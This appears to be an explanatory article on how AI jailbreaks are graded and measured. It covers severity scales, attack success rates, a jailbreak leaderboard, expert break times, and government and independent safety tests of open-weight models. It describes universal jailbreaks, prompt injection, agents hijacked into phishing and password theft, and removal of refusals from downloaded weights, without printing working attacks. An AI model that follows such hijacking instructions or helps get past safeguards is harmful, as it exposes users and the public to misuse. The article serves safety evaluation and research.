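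A jailbreak can score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization, or the reverse, because the first concerns skill in hacking and the second concerns skill in using language models. For example, a jailbreak that requires an expert in language models could still produce something that even an experienced hacker could not have made alone.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. If someone had used a jailbroken model to discover the flaw then, when no other tool or model could, the jailbreak would have been serious. A jailbreak used to find the same flaw today gets level 0. The model does essentially the same thing in both cases, but the attacker gains nothing today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

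A grade can therefore become outdated even if the developer fixes nothing. Around the time of Fable 5's release, Anthropic predicted that other companies could release similarly capable models with fewer protections within six to twelve months. If that happens, a jailbreak of Fable 5 that was serious in June 2026 could be minor by mid-2027. A grade is hard to interpret without knowing its date and which tools the graders compared the jailbreak with.

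### Hard cases for the scale

The scale is least informative about safeguards when a jailbroken model produces something that weaker models also produce. In June, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same ones. Since the capability gain was close to zero, the result would probably get level 0. That is reasonable as a judgment of harm, because an attacker could have used one of the other models, but it would not show that the researchers had bypassed filters Anthropic had set to block this kind of request.

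Anthropic counted this kind of success against Fable 5's safeguards in its own tests. It chose hacking tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards and not a lack of skill. Anyone who got Fable 5 to complete such a task would have gained little, because Opus 4.6 has no safeguards that block hacking requests. Anthropic was still right to count these successes, since a method that works on an easy task may work on a hard one.

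Another reason for outsiders to demonstrate jailbreaks on easy or harmless tasks is that publishing a dangerous output could cause harm. Public demonstrations will therefore tend to get low grades, even if the method behind them is powerful. Grading the method fairly requires trying it on harder tasks, which the developer is often in the best position to do.

A jailbreak gets the lowest score for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and the highest if it is public, so publishing one to prove that it exists also makes it more severe. This is sensible as a measure of immediate danger, but it limits what readers can learn from Anthropic's later sentence about critical jailbreaks of Fable 5.1. A tester could find a powerful and broad method and report it in confidence, and that sentence would still be true unless Anthropic chose to raise the grade. The grade also depends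 on the assumption that no attacker has found the same method independently.

Developers also change what they block. Anthropic allows some searches of source code in Fable 5.1 that Fable 5 would have blocked, so the same answer could require a jailbreak in one version but not in the next. A fall in reported jailbreaks would therefore not be enough to show that the newer version had stronger safeguards. The severity scale handles this case fairly well, because capability gain depends on what attackers can already do, not on what the developer blocks.

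Finally, the scale covers only cybersecurity, so it doesn't apply to the firebomb instructions from GPT-5 or to most of what Pliny posted. A similar scale for biology would have to measure how much a model adds to what people can already find and do, which is harder than checking whether a scanner detects a known flaw.

### Who does the grading

Developers have good reasons to give their own failures low severity grades. A high grade could put off customers. Developers also have to consider how officials will react, now that a US government directive in June 2026 has led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. The companies that Anthropic named as partners in drafting the scale also develop AI models, so they share some of these interests. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by Gleave and co-authors, reports that developers listen to outside testers but contest the severity of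 what they find. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release and so has better access to them than most finders do.

The rule that graders can raise a level but not lower it only partly protects against this bias. A developer that wanted a low grade could get one earlier in the process by giving low scores on the individual criteria. The score for capability gain matters most, because a zero there ends the grading.

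But jailbreak claims without a severity grade can mislead people too. A headline that a model "fell" within a day doesn't distinguish a firebomb recipe from a working cyberattack, and the people who find jailbreaks have their own reasons to make them sound serious. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposal to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software. As with that system, anyone can apply the published criteria and explain why they disagree with the developer's score.

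Outsiders can readily challenge a score for capability gain by giving the same task to other public models. Anthropic made this easier in June by naming the models it had used for comparison. Breadth is harder to check because a tester needs to know the method and try it on many tasks. Only the developer can search its records for signs that attackers have already used the method. A low grade therefore deserves more trust when the developer publishes the score for each criterion and lets an independent tester try the method.

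## Measuring how strong safeguards are

A severity grade describes one jailbreak, so it is little help in judging which of two models is harder to break. Two models may each have one reported jailbreak, even though a beginner broke the first immediately and a specialist needed a hundred attempts to break the second. Popular models also attract more attackers, so the number of public reports partly reflects how many people tried. To compare models, testers have to use the same attacks and harmful requests on each one and score every answer the same way.

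### Success rates

Testers usually report an attack success rate, but they use the term for two quantities. The rate per request is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains the blocked help at least once. The rate per attempt is the share of all attempts that obtain it. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at each of 100 requests and succeeds 20 times in total. The rate per attempt is 2%. The rate per request is 20% if every success came on a different request, but 2% if they all came on the same two requests.

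The share of requests a model answers can be much higher than the share of attempts it answers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind a ranking by FAR.AI, describes a test in which four models received each harmful request ten times without a jailbreak. A request counted as answered if the model complied at least once. Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's company xAI, answered 7 of 36 technical requests about radiological and nuclear threats, or 19%. Its rate per attempt could be anywhere from 2%, if it complied with each of the seven only once, to 19%, if it complied every time.

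Developers report both worst-case and average rates, sometimes in one document. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives jailbreak results as worst-case rates, which are harder to keep high when attackers get more tries. For one test of prompt injection (slipping instructions into a model's input to override its rules), it instead gives an average over all attempts, so comparing the two numbers would not show whether jailbreaks or prompt injection is the worse problem.

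A safeguard that blocks every attempt in a test may still fail often enough to be useful to an attacker. Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts to bypass a safeguard and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 1% per attempt, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. But at a 1% rate, an attacker's chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and a program can make 100 attempts quickly. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 failures in a row, and an attacker could still have a chance of almost 10% in 100 attempts.

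Both calculations assume that each attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. Attackers who adapt break this assumption, because they change their next attempt in response to a refusal and their chances tend to improve. Once something works, they can reuse it, and their success rate may jump from almost zero to almost 100%. Testers can also break the assumption by accident. If they send 300 requests using a single technique that the developer has already blocked, all 300 will fail for the same reason, and the testers will have learned about only one technique. The calculations can also overstate an attacker's chances, because OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts that keep trying.

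### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI's leaderboard, published in July 2026, compared four models through their APIs: Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. They adapted most of the techniques because developers tend to block the exact wording of well-known attacks. They then combined the techniques into 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed the other 500.

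The test has 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. FAR.AI calls an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the requests in a domain. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues began with eight requests per domain and dropped any attack that succeeded on fewer than half. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 more requests, with the same cutoff, and used all 72 requests only for attacks that passed both rounds.

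| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-designed attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The counts understate the expert's advantage, because the expert's set of attacks was half the size of the random set. Against Grok 4.5, 6% of the random attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 77% of the expert's. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2% and 46%. The expert's attacks, which were not tuned to any particular model, tended to work best where the random attacks did, so they probably exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently.

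*Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not* (2026), by F5 Labs, the research arm of a security vendor, also reports that Fable 5 entered the lab's August security ranking at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. Such rankings go out of date quickly. In a later version of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, the newer Grok 4.7 was third.

The weakest part of FAR.AI's method is the grading. An attack counted as a success only if GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave the answer a high enough score on each of three measures. Timm and colleagues checked 600 answers by hand and found that the grader wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the real successes. They concluded that they may have undercounted jailbreaks, but that the comparison between models still holds.

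Because an attack has to score 75% to count as universal, the successes that the grader missed could change the results. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology, the grader missed a third of the real successes, so with evenly spread misses an attack that worked every time would score only about 67%. The misses can't have been quite that even, because ten of the expert's attacks on the older Grok 4.3 did reach 75% in biology. Still, they make it hard to interpret one of the more reassuring results, that no attack was universal in biology against Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

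Fable 5 probably did well largely because of its filters. When FAR.AI sent the 360 requests without any jailbreak, Anthropic's API blocked all of them before the model could answer. OpenAI's API blocked most of the biology and cyber requests to GPT-5.6 Sol but few of the others, and left the model to refuse the rest. The leaderboard does not measure how often a model blocks harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would tie for first place. Both leaders face a trade-off between blocking harmful requests and allowing harmless ones, since Fable 5 has a wide safety margin and OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter cyber safeguards for Sol can get in the way of legitimate users.

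Along with the ranking, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under the standard, no known or easily discovered combination of these techniques should reliably get dangerous help from a model. The justification is that several developers already run defenses that stop such attacks and have described them publicly, so a developer whose model fails has left out protection it could have copied. FAR.AI does not treat a pass as proof of security, because the standard leaves out many kinds of attack. A pass only modestly supports a developer's claim that its safeguards are state of the art, though a fail can refute it. A pass will also mean less over time if developers train their models against the published techniques and FAR.AI does not add new ones, though it plans to.

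### What the dollar figures measure

FAR.AI calculated the average costs for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by dividing what it spent on random attacks against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. It did the same for single domains, which gave $24 for Grok 4.5 in cyber. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes $58 as enough for an attack that got harmful information out of Grok 4.5 in every domain. The technical report does not support this, because the $58 there is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and none was universal in biology.

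An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding a first one and confirming that it is reliable. This estimate includes about 100 test requests for each promising attack and counts near-identical successes as a single weakness. Excluding biology, it ranges from $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Cyber is Grok 4.5's weakest domain in the launch announcement, at $24, but the most expensive of the four to jailbreak in this estimate, at $206. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, so it is much more reliable than the dollar figures.

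FAR.AI found no jailbreaks for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the $14,000 figure cannot be an average cost per jailbreak. It comes from the same reasoning as the 300 failed attempts. Finding no universal jailbreak in a set of attacks is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about three per set. At that rate, someone trying attacks at random would go through about a third of a set, on average, before finding one, which FAR.AI estimates would cost $14,200. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same figure in biology. The figure mostly reflects how long FAR.AI searched, and it would have been higher if FAR.AI had tried more attacks and still found nothing. Because it is an expected cost, a lucky attacker could pay much less.

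All of these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Most people don't have it, and would have to build something similar or do the work by hand. They might also lose their accounts. But an expert could probably find a jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for much less than $58, given how many of the expert-designed attacks worked.

FAR.AI checked that the answers were specific and relevant but not that they were correct. The price is therefore for getting a model to cooperate, and its answers may not be useful help with a weapon. Timm and colleagues cite research suggesting that stronger models lose little of their ability when jailbroken, which would make the lack of a correctness check less important for the newest models.

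### The universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol

FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of July 13, 2026, after its release on July 9. According to OpenAI, the AI Security Institute had already attacked the model's safeguards in several rounds before launch and found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. Some of them kept working through long tasks in which the model acted as an agent, finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them. The jailbroken model seemed to keep its hacking skills. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks by launch, but the institute expected that more testing would find similar ones.

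The institute's testers had information that customers do not get. They knew the exact wording of the policy that the safeguards enforce, could read the reasoning of the AI model that monitors conversations, and saw immediately how the classifiers labeled each attempt. An attacker with black-box access would probably need longer.

The institute's findings are consistent with FAR.AI's result. FAR.AI prepared its attacks in advance and left out methods that adapt to a model's responses, because running them across the whole test would have cost too much. It also tested answers in a chat, while some of the institute's jailbreaks worked on agents carrying out long tasks. The specific jailbreaks the institute reported may also have stopped working by July 13. FAR.AI has been open about these limits. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, its head, Adam Gleave, says the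 test is deliberately not the hardest possible. The article on disclosure that Gleave co-wrote in August also mentions a universal jailbreak that got Sol to help with cyberattacks.

FAR.AI's result therefore shows that fixed combinations of mostly public techniques did not reliably work on Sol that week. It does not rule out universal jailbreaks, and the institute's record suggests that Sol probably had some.

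OpenAI's own search had similar limits. The company used more than 700,000 hours of graphics processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as without the jailbreak. With blocking on, it solved 10.0%, and after OpenAI improved the safeguards, it solved none. That last result applies only to the one attack OpenAI had just blocked. The institute's testers used other methods and found different ways past the safeguards.

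Much the same happened with the previous model, GPT-5.5. The universal jailbreak that the institute developed in April worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version. About two months later, FAR.AI ran its 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak. The two tests can't show whether the updates worked or FAR.AI's attacks were too weak to find what the institute had found.

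For Fable 5, the institute's partly successful attack before launch is more informative than FAR.AI's result about what a determined expert could do.

### How long experts need

By December 2025, when the UK AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. Success alone therefore doesn't show which models have stronger safeguards, so the institute also measures how long its experts take. The report compares two leading models released six months apart, both tested on biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier model's safeguards in about 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the later model's took over seven hours and required a new method.

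The time needed to get past a model's safeguards also depends on the kind of request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Xander Davies said that companies put most of their effort into a few kinds of misuse, and that his team could get past the safeguards for other kinds in about 10 minutes. A model can therefore look robust in an accurate system card while people post genuine toxic answers from it online the same day. Davies also described large differences between companies, with some of the latest models taking about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. More capable models were not reliably better defended. In data from a public attack contest, the institute found almost no correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and its resistance to attack.

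Newer figures come from tests of single models: six hours for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and "within hours" for many of the jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures do not show that safeguards stopped improving after the seven-hour result of 2025, because that result was for biology and the newer ones are for cyber, where legitimate and malicious requests are harder to tell apart. The testers of Sol also had more practice by then and an unusual amount of information about the safeguards.

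Expert time is easier to interpret than FAR.AI's prices because it includes skilled labor and allows the attacker to adapt, but luck affects it a great deal. Even if two models were equally hard to break, and the expert's chance of success was the same in every minute of work, the times from one attack on each would differ by a factor of ten or more in almost one comparison out of five, and by 40 or more in about one out of 20. The gap between 10 minutes and seven hours probably reflects a real difference in difficulty, since the second attack needed a new method. A gap between 30 minutes and five hours would be much less convincing if it came from one attack on each model.

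Outsiders also cannot repeat the comparison in the trends report, because the institute did not name the two models. And the time is only how long the first person takes to find a jailbreak. If that person publishes the method, then until the developer blocks it, the next attacker may need only minutes.

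## Independent tests of open-weight models, from DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3

Outsiders can repeat a test on an open-weight model years later because its weights stay the same. They may be unable to do this with a model that runs on the developer's servers. They can also modify an open-weight model and control settings such as the temperature, which determines how much chance affects the model's choice of words.

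Downloaded weights do not include the developer's system-level safeguards, so tests of the weights and of the hosted service can give very different results. If a test finds a fault, the developer also cannot fix copies already downloaded.

Few outsiders have the hardware to run the largest open-weight models. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026). Testers with less hardware have to use a smaller related model, a compressed copy, or a copy on another company's servers, and any of these may behave differently from the original. For example, Agarwal's *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (2026) compared Moonshot's own service with the official weights on another company's servers. Moonshot's service had its filter and the model's reasoning mode switched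 on, while the other copy had neither, so any difference in behavior could come from the filter, the reasoning or both.

### How unsafe was DeepSeek-R1?

In January 2025, DeepSeek, another Chinese company, released the weights of R1, a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. Researchers at Cisco, which sells network and security products, and the University of Pennsylvania soon tested it on 50 requests drawn at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests. A program searched for a jailbreak for each request, and the assessment cost less than $50. The attack success rate, the share of requests for which the program found a jailbreak, was 100% for R1 and 26% for a preview version of OpenAI's o1.

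Other models also did badly in the same test. Readers pointed out in the comments that OpenAI's GPT-4o, a closed model, had a rate of 86%, and that Meta's Llama did not do much better than R1. Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have compromised R1's safety, but the test could not show this because it compared finished models, not training methods. Cisco also concluded that companies should add guardrails from outside suppliers, advice it could profit from because it has its own AI security product.

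Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025), a team from the Spanish universities of Mondragon and Seville, got a much lower figure in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*. They used a program to write 1,260 unsafe requests on 14 topics, in various styles and kinds of persuasion, but did not search for a jailbreak for each one. They judged 151 of DeepSeek-R1's answers unsafe (12%), compared with 15 from OpenAI's o3-mini (1.2%).

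They tested a 70-billion-parameter version of R1, which DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on examples generated with R1, because the full 671-billion-parameter model was too large for their server. DeepSeek did not train its smaller models with reinforcement learning, the stage in which R1 received rewards for safe answers. The 12% may therefore reflect Llama's behavior as much as R1's.

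Arrieta and colleagues tested o3-mini before its release, through OpenAI's API, where a filter blocked 565 of the 1,260 requests. They counted all of these as safe and acknowledged that they had tested OpenAI's whole system, not just the model. Of the 695 requests that got through, about 2% led to unsafe answers. Without the filter, o3-mini would have matched DeepSeek's 151 unsafe answers only if it had answered 24% of the blocked requests unsafely. So the model alone was probably safer than DeepSeek's, but by an unknown margin.

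The team's earlier results for older OpenAI models make a fairer comparison, because OpenAI did not yet use this filter. On the same requests, before any manual checks, GPT-4 gave 59 unsafe answers, GPT-4o gave 79, and the DeepSeek model gave 161. That is two to three times as many as the OpenAI models, not ten times.

DeepSeek published its own detailed safety results later, in an expanded version of its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 topics and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 across both languages. On its own, R1 answered 25.2% of them unsafely. When DeepSeek randomly combined the questions with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232, the share of unsafe answers rose to 85.9%.

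DeepSeek's hosted service adds what the company calls a risk control system. It checks each user's message against a list of keywords and sends matching conversations to an older model, DeepSeek-V3, which compares the answer with a list of safety standards. The system can then retract the answer. With this system, R1 gave unsafe answers to 8.5% of plain questions and 4.3% of questions with a jailbreak. The rate was lower with jailbreaks because the service rejected 87.3% of those questions, compared with 27.3% of the plain ones. Jailbreaks often contain suspicious wording, and DeepSeek had instructed the reviewing model to check for them. DeepSeek did not report testing whether an attacker who knew about the filter could evade it by avoiding that wording.

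| Tester | System tested | Requests | Harmful or unsafe results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania | R1 | 50 from HarmBench, with a search for jailbreaks | 100% of requests |
| Arrieta and colleagues | 70-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output | 1,260, without a search for jailbreaks | 12% of answers |
| DeepSeek | R1 alone | 1,120 of its own questions | 25.2% of answers |
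| DeepSeek | R1 alone | The same kind of questions, with random jailbreaks | 85.9% of answers |
| DeepSeek | R1 with risk control | Plain questions | 8.5% of answers |
| DeepSeek | R1 with risk control | Questions with random jailbreaks | 4.3% of answers |

Cisco's 100% jailbreak success rate and DeepSeek's 85.9% are closer than they look, because DeepSeek picked jailbreaks at random while Cisco's program searched for one that worked on each request. If a random jailbreak works 85.9% of the time and each attempt is independent, at least one of two attempts will work on 98% of requests.

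Test results depend as much on the choice of questions as on the choice of attack. In DeepSeek's test without a jailbreak, R1 on its own gave safe answers to only 35.0% of HarmBench requests, compared with about three quarters of the company's own questions. DeepSeek attributed much of the gap to copyright, since R1 would write out song lyrics on request, which HarmBench counts as a failure. Cisco's 50 requests covered six of HarmBench's seven categories, but its article names only four, so readers cannot tell how many of the successful attacks were this mild. Results also depend on which parts of a response are graded. When DeepSeek hid R1's written reasoning and graded only the final answer, the HarmBench score rose from 35.0% to 58.0%.

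DeepSeek claimed that R1 alone was about as safe as GPT-4o. In DeepSeek's own tests with plain questions, 25.2% of R1's answers and 22.0% of GPT-4o's were unsafe, which supports the claim. The jailbreak results do not support it, since the rates were 85.9% for R1 and 30.4% for GPT-4o, although any filters in OpenAI's service would have helped GPT-4o. Cisco's test, in which both models did very badly, fits the claim better.

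The company also claimed that risk control raised R1 to a "superior standard" of safety. This claim concerns the hosted service, so testing the weights elsewhere cannot refute it. Cisco did not state whether it tested the weights or the service. If it tested the weights, its result is evidence of how R1 would behave for anyone who downloaded it, and DeepSeek had warned in its paper that such users need their own filters. The Spanish result concerns a different model, so it neither supports nor refutes either claim.

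### Why R1 was easy to jailbreak

R1 and DeepSeek-V3 come from the same base model, so comparing them gives better evidence about training than Cisco's comparison of models from different companies. In DeepSeek's jailbreak test, V3 on its own gave unsafe answers 36.4% of the time, compared with 85.9% for R1. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an academic study, also found evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than V3. R1 could also write jailbreaks that worked on itself and on small models from Google and Meta.

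Training a model to reason might weaken its refusals, or DeepSeek might have done too little safety training. The company labeled 106,000 prompts with answers as safe or unsafe, but it used the resulting rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of training. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) points toward the second explanation. It retrained models from the R1 series to refuse harmful requests and reported that they still reasoned as well as before. Outsiders can do this kind of experiment only on models with open weights.

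DeepSeek tested R1 in 50 languages and concluded that it had no obvious weakness in any of them, because its safety score never fell below 60 out of 100. An independent study, *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025), found a considerable difference in safety between Chinese and English. Both findings could be right, because two languages can have very different scores that are both above 60.

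What counts as unsafe also depends on who writes the test. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) took its categories from a Chinese government standard. DeepSeek's risk control system requires answers to respect local policies and forbids explaining how to get around network restrictions, so it retracts some answers that a tester in another country would not consider unsafe.

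### How CAISI tests Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has published the most detailed government tests of Chinese open-weight models, which President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek model it considered most secure, a revised version of R1, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on the same model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow an attacker's malicious instructions instead of doing the user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

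TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights locally rather than through the company's API. The 94% is therefore comparable to the 85.9% that DeepSeek reported for the original R1 without risk control, but it does not show how often DeepSeek's own service would have complied.

By 2026, CAISI had a fairly settled method for measuring capability. It downloads the weights, runs them on its own cloud servers with the developer's recommended settings, and repeats at least one of the developer's published results to check that the setup works. It then runs a range of benchmarks, including PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. Because PortBench is private, developers cannot train models on its tasks, but outsiders also cannot check its quality.

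To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrows a technique from school testing called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results together, then puts the abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, that model scored 800 points and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999. The formula therefore predicts that Opus 4.6 would succeed about three times in four on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

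CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's own figures made it look level with models only about two months old. The assessments differed mostly because CAISI and DeepSeek chose different tests. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. V4 Pro slightly beat Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics benchmarks but trailed it by 14 to 17 points on a hacking benchmark, PortBench and a non-public test of abstract reasoning.

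A single ability score hides this pattern and depends on how much weight each subject gets. CAISI weighted five domains equally, and an evaluator who cared mainly about mathematics would have found a much smaller gap. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance, which makes it harder to argue that it picked them to make V4 Pro look weak. One of its charts is less careful, because it shows DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks beside a selection from CAISI's own suite that contains only benchmarks on which V4 Pro lags. The eight-month estimate does not depend on that chart.

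### Where CAISI and Z.ai disagreed

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. CAISI ran a compressed copy of the model because Z.ai appeared to serve the same version to its users. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, to rule out setup mistakes and check that compression had not made the model noticeably worse.

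Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when the models used similar amounts of text. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Overall, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

Reproducing Z.ai's scores makes it unlikely that CAISI had a faulty copy of the model, but it is weaker evidence that the coding comparison was fair. GPQA-Diamond and AIME consist of questions with short answers, while a coding agent's score depends heavily on the harness and on how much text the model may use. CAISI acknowledged that its scores on another coding benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators' for these reasons. Even on mathematics, GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommended.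 Reproducing one of Z.ai's coding results as well would have been a stronger check.

Z.ai published no results on safeguards, hacking or resistance to hijacking, so CAISI had no claims to check on these subjects and ran its own tests. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. None of 31 public attacks hijacked it when it was acting as an agent. In biology, it answered more sensitive questions than the American models but fewer than other Chinese ones.

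GLM-5.2 did much worse when the requests did not sound malicious. CAISI gave it ten tasks that required developing a working attack on a known software flaw, and it never refused. Testing it with only the 30 malicious requests would have made its safeguards against hacking look fairly good.

### Are the comparisons with American models fair?

CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards when it compared their capabilities with GLM-5.2's, so that refusals would not hide what the American models could do. It used their public versions, with filters on, to compare safeguards. It tested GLM-5.2 without filters throughout, because people who run the model themselves get no filters.

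This is a reasonable way to compare what people can obtain, but it does not show whose training produces better refusals, because only the American models had filters. The 2025 comparison of DeepSeek with four American models has a similar problem. One of the four, OpenAI's gpt-oss, has open weights and would have been the natural comparison, but the announcement gives only a combined figure for the American models.

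GLM-5.2 was weaker at hacking than Opus 4.8, but ordinary customers cannot use Opus 4.8 without its filters. For an attacker, a weaker model that never refuses may be more useful than a stronger one whose filters keep blocking requests. A finding that a Chinese model is months behind therefore does not show that its release adds little risk.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the 2025 results in political terms, calling them an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and arguing that they showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes a reaction that treated them as confirming long-standing warnings about Chinese models. The tests are good evidence against giving an agent based on DeepSeek's bare weights access to important accounts. But they provide little evidence about systems to which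 a company has added its own filters, and none about foreign models in general.

CAISI also describes itself as the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government, so it has reasons to present American companies favorably, but not all of its later findings favored them. In 2025, it reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but in 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also reported that GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks and hijacking better than other Chinese models. Anyone with enough hardware can repeat the public parts of these tests.

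Some of CAISI's evaluations leave out safeguards. Its evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025 reported on capability and censorship but not on jailbreaks, and its evaluation of V4 Pro did not cover safeguards either. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. Those results help people judge whether the model is a reliable source of information, but not whether it would help with an attack.

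### An old jailbreak on DeepSeek V4 Pro

FAR.AI filled this gap for V4 Pro in May 2026 with *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026). The model refused every harmful request the researchers made directly, on subjects including biological weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. But three simple attacks each succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain. The quickest took about 15 minutes of work because someone had already posted it on social media as a jailbreak for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on V4 Pro unchanged.

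This result is more damaging because the jailbreak was already known. DeepSeek either did not try it before release, or tried it and released the model anyway. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so attackers could get more than weak or confused answers.

Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's official API, not downloaded weights. When DeepSeek reported the 4.3% figure for R1, it described a risk control system as part of its official services. Either that system also covered the V4 Pro API and failed almost completely against these attacks, or API customers lacked the protection that had improved DeepSeek's results for R1. FAR.AI's test can't show which explanation is correct. DeepSeek could still add a filter to the API, but not to the copies of V4 Pro that people have downloaded, where the old jailbreak will keep working.

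### Removing a model's safeguards

CAISI warned that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards by altering it so that it stops refusing, however well it resists jailbreaks. CAISI therefore described its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. A low attack success rate for an open-weight model mainly shows that casual users will have some difficulty misusing it.

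According to *Guardrails Under Test*, a study of terrorist misuse, attempts to remove refusals from a model near the frontier do not reliably work, often make the model worse, and can change its behavior in other ways. A tester therefore cannot assume that a modified copy has all the abilities of the original.

It can also be hard to tell whether a modification has worked. *White-Box Attacks on the Best Open-Weight Model* describes experiments on the internals of Kimi K2.5, another Moonshot model. The standard test mainly detected direct refusals, so an altered model that told a bedtime story instead of answering would have counted as a success. The experimenter had to use another language model to judge whether the answers addressed the question.

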